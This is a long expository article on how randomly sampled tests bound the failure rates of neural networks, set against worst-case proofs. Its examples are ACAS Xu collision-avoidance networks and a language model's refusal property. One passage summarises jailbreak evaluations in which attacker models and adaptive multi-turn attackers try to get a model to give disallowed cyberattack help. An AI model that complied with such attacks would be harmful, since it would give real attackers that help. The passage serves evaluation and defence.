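# Random Sampling and Worst-Case Guarantees in Checking Learned Components

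## Learned components and the kinds of claim made about them

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. A programmer picks a structure and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Image classifiers, language models and some aircraft controllers are learned components. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explained that people usually build one because they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for computing the outputs from the inputs.

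That also makes the result hard to check, because nobody can read the numbers in a trained network the way a reviewer reads code. Engineers rely on other methods, four of which matter here. Sampled verification runs the component on randomly drawn inputs and uses the number of failures to bound how often it fails. Attack search uses optimization to look for an input that makes the component fail. A complete solver works through the component's arithmetic until it either proves that no input in a given set causes a failure or finds one that does. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a majority vote over its outputs on many noisy copies of the input. The size of the majority gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the vote, apart from a small chance that the estimate of the majority was wrong.

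The word "verification" is used for more than one of these kinds of claim. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) used it in *SAVER* for a toolbox that draws random samples, while Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used it in *Reluplex* for a solver that accounts for every input in a region. A network that has passed one check may well fail the other.

### An aircraft controller and a language model

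ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of its own aircraft (the ownship) and a nearby one (the intruder) to issue one of five advisories: clear of conflict, meaning the ownship can hold its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

The reference design is a set of lookup tables, not a learned component. According to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, there are five tables, one for each possible previous advisory, and each covers nearly 90 million encounter states. For every state, the table lists an expected cost for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes the table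 as too large for current avionics and presents networks trained to approximate it. Katz and colleagues report that the table takes 2 gigabytes and the networks less than 3 megabytes.

There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That leaves five inputs for each network: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the two speeds. Each network outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The networks are tiny by current standards, with 300 ReLU units each, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Researchers still use them as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,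 2026) describes the 2026 round of the annual solver competition, which included 186 ACAS Xu problems.

A property is a condition on inputs and outputs that someone can check for any single input. It usually has two halves, a precondition $P$ on the input and a postcondition $Q$ on the output, and it holds for a component $f$ if

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

Property 3 of the ACAS Xu set concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. In Katz and colleagues' version, $P$ requires a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second and an intruder speed of at least 960. $Q$ requires that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. A failure, which solvers report as a counterexample, is an input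 that satisfies $P$ while its output violates $Q$. Checking one input means running the network once and comparing five numbers.

The second example is a language model that must refuse certain requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is supposed to withhold help with cyberattacks, among other things. The property has the same if-then form: if a request asks for disallowed help, the response gives none. But neither half is an inequality between numbers, so a person or another model has to judge whether the response could really have helped, and the property is only as exact as that judgement. Language models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can pass once and fail the next time. The definitions still apply if the random numbers count as part of the input.

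### Three claims

Write $F$ for the set of all failures of a component. A *probability claim* bounds the failure probability, the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution $D$ is a failure:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in F]\le\varepsilon.$$

In other words, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs that $D$ produces are failures. The claim is specific to $D$, and the failure probability can be very different under another distribution, as it is for ACAS Xu. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their lookup tables on every state in two sets. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the table's answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where the table's answer was a turn. If the property is "same advisory as the table", the first of these networks has a failure probability of about 2 percent for states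 drawn from the first set and about 43 percent for states drawn from the second.

A *worst-case claim*, or worst-case guarantee once someone has proved it, has no distribution in it:

$$\forall x\in S:\; x\notin F.$$

The worst-case claim is that no input in the set $S$ is a failure. It is useful when there is an adversary, meaning someone or something that chooses inputs to cause a failure, because it covers every input the adversary could choose from $S$. If $S$ contains everything that $D$ can produce, the worst-case claim implies a failure probability of zero. The converse does not hold, even for $\varepsilon=0$, because under a continuous distribution a single failing point has probability zero, but an adversary can still choose it.

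A *mixed claim* combines a random draw with an adversary:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists\,\delta\in\Delta:\; x+\delta\in F\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the perturbation set, which contains the changes that the adversary may make to an input, often all changes up to a fixed size. For all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of randomly drawn inputs, no change in $\Delta$ causes a failure. An input is first drawn at random, and the adversary then changes it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective for training against attacks, which follows the same order because it averages the worst loss over perturbations across the data.

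Most published robustness figures for image classifiers are mixed claims. A worst-case claim about "all photographs of stop signs" needs a set $S$ that contains those photographs and little else, but as Cordeiro and colleagues pointed out, there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive. People therefore take known examples and put a small region around each. In one competition benchmark, the proposers randomly selected three test images of German road signs for each of three networks and posed one problem for each of five perturbation sizes around each image, for a total of 45 problems.

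Two scores summarize such checks. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs classified correctly under every perturbation that a given attack tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof guarantees correct classification over the whole perturbation set. For the same classifier, test inputs and perturbation set, the true share lies between them:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true share}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}.$$

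Robust accuracy can be too high because an attack can miss a failure, and certified accuracy can be too low because a proof method can fail to verify an input that is robust. One minus the true share of robust inputs in a finite test sample estimates the probability in the mixed claim. Neither score gives a guarantee against an adversary who also chooses the starting image. If certified accuracy is 60 percent, the other 40 percent of the images have no guarantee, and such an adversary will start from those.

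The estimate also requires the test inputs to be a random sample. Solver benchmarks often violate this requirement on purpose. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark (small photographs in 100 classes), the proposers drew 100 random test images for each of two networks, then filtered out those that a simple method could verify, to keep the problems hard. The share of the remaining problems that a solver proves is a poor measure of the network, though it is a fair measure of the solver.

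Zhang and colleagues also defined "probabilistic robustness", which is a probability claim, although its name suggests a mixed one. It is the probability that a classifier still labels a given input correctly when random, non-adversarial noise perturbs it. They trained 229 models and compared this kind of robustness with robustness to attacks. Training against attacks generally improved both. Models trained against random noise were more accurate on clean images and did well under noise, but were less robust to attacks.

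The refusal example splits in the same way. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI reports the share refused with a 95 percent confidence interval. That supports a probability claim about prompts of that kind. OpenAI warned that the older models' scores on these prompts are not representative of real traffic, so the claim again depends on $D$. In another test, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is close to robust accuracy, with $n$ attempts in place of a perturbation set. OpenAI also reported that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is informative, but the 91.5 percent figure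 does not estimate how often an ordinary user gets disallowed help, and it does not bound what a new attacker could do.

### A small cube of failures

Take a component with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that its failures fill exactly one cube of side 0.01 somewhere inside this space and that everything else is fine. The volume of the cube is

$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}.$$

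If $D$ is uniform, the failure probability is one in ten billion. A tester who draws a million inputs has a $1-(1-10^{-10})^{1{,}000{,}000}$ chance of hitting the cube, or about 1 in 10,000. The test will almost certainly find nothing, and a report of "very rare failures" would be true, but the worst-case claim over the whole space is false. An adversary who finds one point in the cube can make the component fail every time by submitting it.

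The mixed claim falls somewhere in between, depending on the perturbation set. If the adversary can move each input by up to 0.1, it can reach a failure from any starting point in a larger cube of side 0.21 (assuming the small cube is not near the edge of the space). The share of such starting points is $0.21^5$, or about 4 in 10,000, which is about four million times the share of points that are failures themselves. If the adversary can move each input by only 0.01, the share drops to $0.03^5$, about 2 in 100 million.

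A region that small can matter in practice. The precondition of Property 3 describes a head-on encounter, the very situation the system exists for, yet its box takes up only about $2.5\times10^{-8}$ of the full range of inputs that Katz and colleagues used for another of their properties. A million uniform samples from that range would have roughly one chance in forty of landing in the box even once. A sensible tester would sample from inside the box, but the resulting $\varepsilon$ would then apply only to the box, and a still smaller pocket of failures there could go unnoticed. Katz and colleagues made the same objection to earlier certification work, which had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. They argued that no number of simulations can show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

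### Soundness, completeness and confidence

A checker is sound if it never declares a false property true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A complete solver is a sound checker that, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a failure. The time required can be impractically long, and a complete solver that reaches its time limit also returns "unknown". Sound but incomplete checkers are also common. They compute a range that is sure to contain every possible output, but if the range is too loose, they cannot distinguish a real failure from an overestimate of the range.

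Attack search, by contrast, can find an input on which the component fails, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the component on that input. If the search finds no such input, one may still exist. When two solvers disagree, the competition rules place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, because it can provide the input.

Unlike a sound checker, sampled verification can give a false bound because of an unlucky draw of test inputs. Confidence is the probability, over the random draw, that the procedure yields a true bound. Suppose a tester declares the failure probability below 1 in 1,000 whenever 1,000 independent random inputs all pass. A component that fails on exactly 1 input in 1,000 passes this test with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 37 percent, so the rule has a confidence of only 63 percent. More samples would raise it. Such a bound is distribution-free,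 meaning that it is valid for any $D$, provided that the test inputs and the inputs in use come from the same $D$.

The probability that a property holds is easy to confuse with the confidence in that result, partly because people often choose similar values for both. In one example, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues required a property to hold with probability 0.999 and also set the confidence to 0.999. The probability describes the network's behavior on future inputs, while the confidence describes the test's reliability, so raising the confidence to 0.999999 would not make the network safer.

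A probability claim can be made without a confidence level. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the input space of ACAS Xu networks into boxes, used a sound checker to label boxes as entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and added up the probability of each group under a Gaussian distribution. For one network, this put the chance of satisfying the property between 0.9847 and 1. The method uses random samples only to decide where to cut, so these bounds hold whichever samples are drawn, provided the inputs follow the assumed Gaussian.

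### The property has to be right

All these methods take the property as given, so a wrongly written property undermines them all equally. Katz and colleagues ran into this with their Property 2, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tried. They concluded that the property was too strict and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

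Katz and colleagues defined Property 2 as requiring that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score. Li and colleagues later described it as requiring that "clear of conflict" not be the chosen advisory, meaning that it must not have the lowest score. An output that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score therefore satisfies the earlier version but violates the later one.

Translating properties into a solver's input format introduces further errors. Engineers write the ACAS Xu properties in feet and radians, while the networks take rescaled numbers. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports that when the platform's developers stated the properties in physical units and left the rescaling to software, one solver's Python interface returned counterexamples to three properties that should have had none. Cordeiro and colleagues complained that VNN-LIB, the common format, had no formally defined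 meaning, made users negate their properties by hand, and needed a couple of thousand lines for a robustness condition that fits on one line of mathematics. A second version of VNN-LIB with a formal grammar came out in 2026, and every benchmark in that year's main competition track had a specification written in it.

Even a correct property about single inputs may not be the one that matters, because an aircraft follows a long series of advisories, each of which changes the next input. None of the ten properties mentions a collision. The 2018 work on compressing the tables found that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation. But *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the early prototype networks together with the motion of the aircraft, and found them unsafe.

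## What a random sample proves

Sampled verification requires a component to run and a source of random inputs. If 2,995 independent inputs all pass, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the component fails on at most 1 in 1,000 inputs from the same distribution. The proof is short, and most other bounds in this field are variations on it.

### When every sample passes

Let $p$ be the failure probability. The tester draws $n$ inputs and declares $p\le\varepsilon$ if all of them pass. The declaration is false only if $p>\varepsilon$, and in that case the chance that all $n$ inputs pass is

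$$(1-p)^n<(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the tester picks $n$ so that $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\delta$, the rule produces a false declaration with probability at most $\delta$, so its confidence is at least $1-\delta$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, the middle expression is 2,994.2, so 2,995 samples are needed. Since $\ln(1/0.05)$ is very close to 3, observing no failures in $n$ samples bounds the failure probability at about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

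Raising the confidence from 95 percent to 99.9999 percent increases the number of samples from 2,995 to 13,809, less than a factor of five. Lowering the bound on the failure probability takes many more, because the number of samples grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. A bound of $10^{-9}$ takes about 3 billion samples without a failure. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, measured about 0.003 seconds per input for large image classifiers running in batches on a GPU. At that speed, 3 billion runs would take 104 days, though a method such as multilevel splitting could reduce the number of runs by steering the sampling towards failures. Testing would take far longer for a language model that has to write a whole answer, which someone then has to judge.

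A component needs a failure rate well below the bound to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on 1 input in 2,000 satisfies $p\le0.001$, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 samples without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. A single failure therefore doesn't show that $p$ is above the bound, but the tester can no longer use this rule to declare that $p$ is below it. An engineer who repairs the component after seeing the failure needs fresh inputs for the next test.

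For the model that must refuse certain requests, 2,995 clean responses to randomly drawn harmful requests would bound the share of unsafe responses at 0.1 percent. If users send a million such requests a day, the bound still allows 1,000 unsafe responses a day.

### When some samples fail

With $k$ failures among $n$ samples, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the largest failure probability under which $k$ or fewer failures would still happen with probability at least $\delta$:

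$$p_U=\max\Big\{p:\;\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

Setting $k=0$ recovers the zero-failure bound. The full Clopper-Pearson interval also has a lower end, calculated the same way from the opposite tail, and uses $\delta/2$ for each end. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, point out that the sum is also a tail of a beta distribution, so $p_U$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of $\text{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k)$, which any statistics package can compute.

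The interval is called exact because its confidence is at least the stated level for every possible $p$. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, studied how much longer this guarantee makes the interval and how many extra samples it requires. The shorter approximate intervals have the right confidence on average, but can fall below it for some values of $p$. For a safety claim, the guarantee seems worth the extra length and samples. The most common approximation, $k/n\pm1.96\sqrt{(k/n)(1-k/n)/n}$, has zero width when there are no failures, so a tester using it would report a failure probability of exactly zero.

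Hoeffding's inequality is easier to work with. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$p\;\le\;\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If 3 of 10,000 randomly sampled inputs fail, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence is 0.078 percent by Clopper-Pearson and 1.25 percent by Hoeffding, sixteen times as high. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin to the observed failure rate. That margin has to cover the most variable case, a component that fails half the time, so it doesn't shrink when failures are rare. The advantage of Hoeffding's bound is that it also holds for averages of graded results, such as a harm score between 0 and 1, where there is no count of failures to put into the Clopper-Pearson formula.

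### Why the size of the model does not matter

These formulas don't depend on how many inputs or parameters the component has. Each test either passes or fails, so estimating the failure rate is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin. If 2,995 random samples produce no failures, they support the same bound for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs as for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, although each run of the language model takes more computation.

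Sampling can check systems that solvers can't handle. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) studied YOLO, a family of networks that find objects in images, in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*. They estimated that even basic range calculations for a network of this size could take more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. YOLO also has a final step that discards overlapping detections, which most solvers don't cover. A tester who only runs the detector and looks at the result doesn't have to model the network or the final step.

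The limit also comes from the formulas using no knowledge of the component, so such knowledge can't improve the bound. Even if an engineer knows that a controller's output changes slowly with its input, the tester still needs 2,995 samples. The bound also doesn't locate the failures, which could be scattered or all in one spot, and no finite number of samples brings $\varepsilon$ to zero. For the small cube of failures described earlier, a million clean samples give a bound of 3 in a million, 30,000 times the real failure probability. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, warned that high-probability certificates "may completely fail in the presence of adversaries", and argued that random noise and adversaries call for different methods.

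The formulas still depend on independent test inputs from the distribution that the component will meet in use.

### Bounds on a score

When a property can be satisfied by a margin, recording only pass or fail discards the size of that margin. For Property 3 of ACAS Xu, a natural score is the network's value for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest value among the other advisories. A positive score is a pass, and a score just above zero is a narrow pass.

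Samuel Wilks showed in 1942 how to bound such scores from a sample's order statistics, meaning its values sorted by size. In the version that Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, used, the chance that at least a fraction $R$ of future scores lie at or above the lowest of $n$ sampled scores is at least

$$1-R^n.$$

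With $R=1-\varepsilon$, this is the zero-failure bound again. The same 2,995 samples now also bound the margin. With 95 percent confidence, at least 99.9 percent of future inputs have a margin at least as large as the lowest one sampled.

Marzari and colleagues used the result to map where a network satisfies a property. They trained decision trees to cut the input space into boxes that seemed to contain only passing inputs, then drew $\ln\delta/\ln R$ new points in each box and discarded the box if any failed. Their algorithm skips the new draw when a box already holds enough passing training points. Wilks's formula doesn't apply to those boxes, because the tree used the same points to choose a box with no failures.

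In conformal prediction, the tester first fixes an error rate $\alpha$, then uses $K$ calibration inputs to find a threshold that new scores will rarely exceed. Here a high score is bad. The threshold is the calibration score with rank $\lceil(K+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. With 999 calibration inputs and $\alpha=0.01$, the threshold is the tenth highest score, and a new score exceeds it with probability at most 1 percent.

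That 1 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. If no scores are tied, the probability of exceeding the threshold for a particular set follows a $\text{Beta}(10,990)$ distribution, and it is above 1 percent for about 46 percent of sets. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence in the set at hand can claim only that this probability is at most 1.6 percent. This limit is the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound for 9 failures in 999 tests, since both come from the same beta distribution.

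Clopper-Pearson suits a threshold that is already set, while conformal prediction suits one that the tester can choose. Dietrich and colleagues found that an earlier paper had confused the two methods by counting failures first and then deriving $\alpha$ from the count, although $\alpha$ has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. They corrected the argument by splitting $\delta$ equally among all possible counts. In the example, this correction raises the bound from 1.6 to 2.7 percent. Clopper-Pearson does not need it.

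The scenario approach, which comes from control engineering, extends the idea from one threshold to several numbers chosen together, such as the centre and radius of a ball that should contain a network's outputs. The tester solves an optimization problem with one constraint per sample and then bounds the probability $V$ that a new sample violates the solution. For convex problems with $d$ adjustable numbers,

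$$\Pr[V>\varepsilon]\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

With $d=1$ the right-hand side is again $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $d=10$, a bound of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence takes about 15,700 samples instead of 2,995. The number of samples needed therefore grows with $d$, the number of quantities that the tester fits to the data, but does not depend on the size of the network's input. In return for the extra samples, the tester can use the same samples to choose the design and to certify it.

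*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proved that conformal prediction is a scenario problem with a single adjustable number, in which the tester discards the highest scores first. It also gives a scenario bound on the expected value of $V$, which is at most $d/(n+1)$ when the tester discards nothing. For one adjustable number and 2,995 samples, this bound is 0.033 percent, a third of what the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence.

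Fitting fewer numbers takes fewer samples. A YOLO network has so many outputs that fitting a separate range to each would take a very large number of samples. Liu and colleagues used a first batch of samples to fix the proportions of a box around the outputs and a second batch to fit one scale factor, so the required size of the second batch doesn't depend on the number of outputs.

Anderson and Sojoudi showed that the result also depends on the goal of the fit. They simulated ten linked units under a neural network controller that lost communication links at random, and fitted a ball to two of the final states, using 581 runs for a failure probability of 5 percent and a confidence of 99.999 percent. The ball optimized to support the safety claim lay inside the safe region, but when they gave heavy weight to keeping the ball small, it crossed the boundary and the proof failed, even though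 the controller and safe region were the same. A tester who wants only the safety margin could fit that one number with 225 runs.

SAVER, the toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, has both a one-number scenario bound and the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which is close to Hoeffding's but holds for every threshold at once. Its score is the signed distance from the output to the edge of the safe set, negative inside and positive outside. If too many samples fall outside, the tool computes how far the set would have to grow. They tried it on three examples, all at 99.9 percent confidence:

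| Example | Required probability of being safe | DKW samples | Scenario samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with heavy-tailed random inputs | 99.9% | 3,800,452 | 12,510 |
| Noisy images of one handwritten 7 | 99% | 38,005 | 1,251 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 90% | 381 | 126 |

The first network met its requirement and the other two examples did not. The sample sizes in the scenario column are higher than necessary because they come from a simplified formula. The exact bound for one number gives 6,905, 688 and 66 samples.

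In each example in the DKW column, the allowed estimation error equals the allowed failure probability, so the inequality supports the requirement only if every sample passes. In that case, the smaller numbers would have been enough. In the taxiing example, a network estimated the aircraft's position from noisy camera images, and the aircraft had to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres. The DKW method widened this limit to 1.9 metres and the scenario method to 2.25. The narrower DKW corridor contained 90 percent of the simulated runs. After subtracting the estimation error of 10 percentage points, the guarantee for future runs is only 80 percent, against 90 percent for the wider corridor.

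The taxiing example also shows an advantage of sampling. Each sample was a complete run of the camera, network, controller and aircraft, so the property could describe where the aircraft ended up, whereas the ACAS Xu properties each describe a single advisory.

### Testing in stages

PROVERO, the tool by Baluta and colleagues, determines how many samples to draw as it runs. The user sets a threshold $\theta$, a tolerance $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. The tool answers "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the failure probability is at most $\theta$, and "no" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the failure probability is above $\theta+\eta$. Between those two values, either answer is acceptable.

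The straightforward approach is to estimate the failure probability to within $\eta/2$. For $\theta=0.1$, $\eta=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$, this takes 55 million samples according to a standard bound of the same family as Hoeffding's. Most of that precision is unnecessary for a component that fails on 30 percent of inputs. PROVERO begins with coarse tests that need few samples, such as whether the failure probability is below 0.15 or above 0.25, and moves to narrower gaps only if these are inconclusive. When the true failure probability is 0.3, it takes 4,246 samples.

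A tester who recalculated a 95 percent bound after every sample, and stopped as soon as it looked good, would have less than 95 percent confidence in the result, because each check is another chance for a lucky run of samples to mislead them. PROVERO avoids this by dividing $\delta$ among all the tests it might run, so that their combined error probability is at most $\delta$.

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 networks for handwritten digits and five large image classifiers. They drew random perturbations of an image up to a fixed size and counted a change of label as a failure. They compared it with ERAN, a sound checker, which ran out of time on all five large classifiers. On the digit networks, ERAN gave no verdict for more than half of the images once perturbations exceeded 0.05 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1), and PROVERO gave a verdict in over 95 percent of the cases that ERAN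 left undecided. But PROVERO's task was easier, because ERAN has to prove that no perturbation changes the label, while a "yes" from PROVERO means that few of them do.

The number of samples needed depends on the tolerance as well as the threshold. In one setting, the threshold $\theta$ was 0.0001 and the tolerance $\eta$ was 0.001, so a "yes" supports a bound of 0.0011, eleven times the nominal threshold. PROVERO used 80,424 samples per image on average, 687 times fewer than the plain approach. Most of that saving comes from how crude the plain approach is, since a fixed test that draws 10,600 samples and answers "yes" for up to four failures meets the same two error limits, by the exact binomial formula. Testing in stages helps most when the true failure probability is far from the threshold, as in the 30 percent example.

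Baluta and colleagues also looked for a link between random failures and attacks. For each image, they found the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still returned "yes" for a threshold of 0.1 percent, and compared it with the smallest perturbation that an attack needed. Across models, the correlation averaged 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for another, though for one of the large classifiers it was only 0.58 and 0.49. Sampling can therefore rank images or models by robustness with little computation. It doesn't establish a perturbation size below which no attack can succeed, and they cautioned that the two quantities are technically different.

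### A local check on every sample

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) combines random sampling with a search or proof around each sampled input, so its certificate rests partly on the sample and partly on these local checks.

Each sampled input $x$ gets two numbers. The first, $r(x)$, is the distance to the nearest input with a different label, according to some local check. The second, $c(x)$, is the probability the classifier assigns to its chosen label. An input counts as a failure at level $(\rho,\kappa)$ if $c(x)\ge\kappa$ but $r(x)<\rho$. This means the classifier assigns its label high probability, but some change smaller than $\rho$ would flip it. The property concerns only the label's stability, so an input with a wrong but stable label passes.

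For a single pair $(\rho,\kappa)$ chosen in advance, the zero-failure bound would be enough, and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$ would take 459 samples. Blohm and colleagues wanted to look at the sample first and then find, for every level of certainty $\kappa$, the largest radius $\rho$ without a failure. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply here, because the tester would be choosing pairs because they had no failures in that sample.

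Their solution uses an $\varepsilon$-net. A sample is an $\varepsilon$-net for a family of regions if every region with probability at least $\varepsilon$ contains a sampled point. Here the family contains the set of failures for every possible pair $(\rho,\kappa)$. If the sample is an $\varepsilon$-net, any region without a sampled point has probability below $\varepsilon$, no matter when or why the tester picked that region.

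The remaining question is how many samples make an $\varepsilon$-net likely. Suppose that $s$ samples miss some region of probability at least $\varepsilon$, and imagine drawing $s$ more. The second batch would very probably put at least $\varepsilon s/2$ points in that region. But if someone shuffles all $2s$ points and deals them into two equal batches, the chance that $\varepsilon s/2$ particular points all land in the second batch is at most $2^{-\varepsilon s/2}$. There are infinitely many regions, but they can pick out only a limited number of different subsets of $2s$ points, at most $(2s)^d$, where $d$ is a measure of the family's complexity called the VC dimension. Adding up the chances gives the condition

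$$\frac{(2s)^d\,2^{-\varepsilon s/2}}{1-e^{-\varepsilon s/8}}\;\le\;\delta.$$

The denominator accounts for the small chance that the second batch has unusually few points in the region. Each region is defined by two one-sided limits, one on $r$ and one on $c$, so $d=2$. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the condition holds from about 6,800 samples. This is about fifteen times the 459 needed for a single pair fixed in advance, because here the pair is chosen after seeing the data.

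The number of samples doesn't grow with the dimension of the input, since an image of any size yields the same two numbers. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list this method among those that need more computation as that dimension grows. The local check does take more computation as the network grows.

The final certificate covers only inputs on which the classifier is sure, so the bound has to be divided by the share of such inputs. If at least a fraction $p_{\min}$ of inputs have $c(x)\ge\kappa$, and the sample contains no failure at level $(\rho,\kappa)$, then with confidence $1-\delta$

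$$\Pr\big[r(x)<\rho\;\big|\;c(x)\ge\kappa\big]<\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

In their main experiments, Blohm and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $p_{\min}=\delta=0.01$. This took 989,534 samples, and the resulting bound is 1 percent.

What the certificate guarantees depends on which of two local checks computes $r(x)$. One is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image in many small steps, each in a direction that makes the classifier more likely to err. It reports the distance to the nearest failure it found, but there may be a nearer one. With PGD, the certificate means that for 99 percent of the inputs on which the classifier is sure, this attack finds no failure within $\rho$, though a better attack might. The other check is auto_LiRPA, a sound checker, so the distances it reports are never too large. With auto_LiRPA, the certificate covers every possible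 change up to $\rho$.

The sound check is much slower. Blohm and colleagues ran auto_LiRPA only on networks for handwritten digits, and relaxed the bound to 5 percent, which cut the number of samples to 31,635. A run still took about four hours for a network with 1.7 million parameters. At that rate, the 989,534 samples for the 1 percent bound would take more than five days. For the largest network, with 9.5 million parameters, they used only PGD, and a run took between 39 minutes and about five hours.

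Blohm and colleagues then tested the certificates on images they had not used to make them. In 211 of 230 runs, the new images were consistent with the certificate. They traced many of the 19 exceptions to particular splits of the data. They had produced their samples by adding random noise to a limited set of images, which only imitates fresh draws from the true distribution. The result supports the sampling half of the method, but it is no evidence about failures that PGD misses. They measured $r(x)$ on the new images with the same local check, so PGD would miss those failures there too.

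## When test inputs stop representing the inputs met in use

The zero-failure bound assumes that a component with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the test inputs are independent. The bound applies to later use only if inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Finally, $p$ must be fixed before anyone draws the sample, which it isn't if a developer used that sample to build or choose the component. If any of these conditions fails, 2,995 tests without a failure still appear to give a bound of 0.1 percent, and a reader can't detect the problem from the results alone.

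### Inputs that come in clusters

Suppose a tester simulates 100 encounters between aircraft and takes 30 consecutive states from each, for 3,000 test inputs. Consecutive states are nearly identical, so a network that passes on one will probably pass on the next. In the extreme case, where each encounter passes or fails as a whole, the tester has only 100 independent results, and the bound at 95 percent confidence is 3 percent. Testing a language model on 30 rewordings of one harmful request causes the same problem.

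The tester can avoid this by taking one state per encounter, or by treating a whole encounter as one test, as in the taxiing example. The tester can also draw inputs uniformly at random from a large log. The draws are then independent even if the log's entries are not, but the bound applies only to inputs in the log, which may cover a single unusual week.

The bound on the average rate holds even if the inputs in use are not independent. But dependence between inputs affects when the failures happen, so all the unsafe responses that the bound allows could come on the same afternoon.

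### How far a bound stretches

Let $D$ be the distribution of test inputs and $D'$ the distribution in use. Drift is a change from one to the other over time. Suppose that no event is more than $w$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$. The set of failures $F$ is itself an event, so

$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}[x\in F]\;\le\; w\,\Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in F]\;\le\; w\varepsilon.$$

The number $w$ is an upper limit on the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is in use than in testing. Sensitivity analyses commonly assume such a limit, according to *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024).

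With $w=10$, the 2,995 clean tests that gave a bound of 0.1 percent in testing give a weaker bound of 1 percent in use. A tester who wants a bound of 0.1 percent in use has to show 0.01 percent in testing, which takes 29,956 clean tests.

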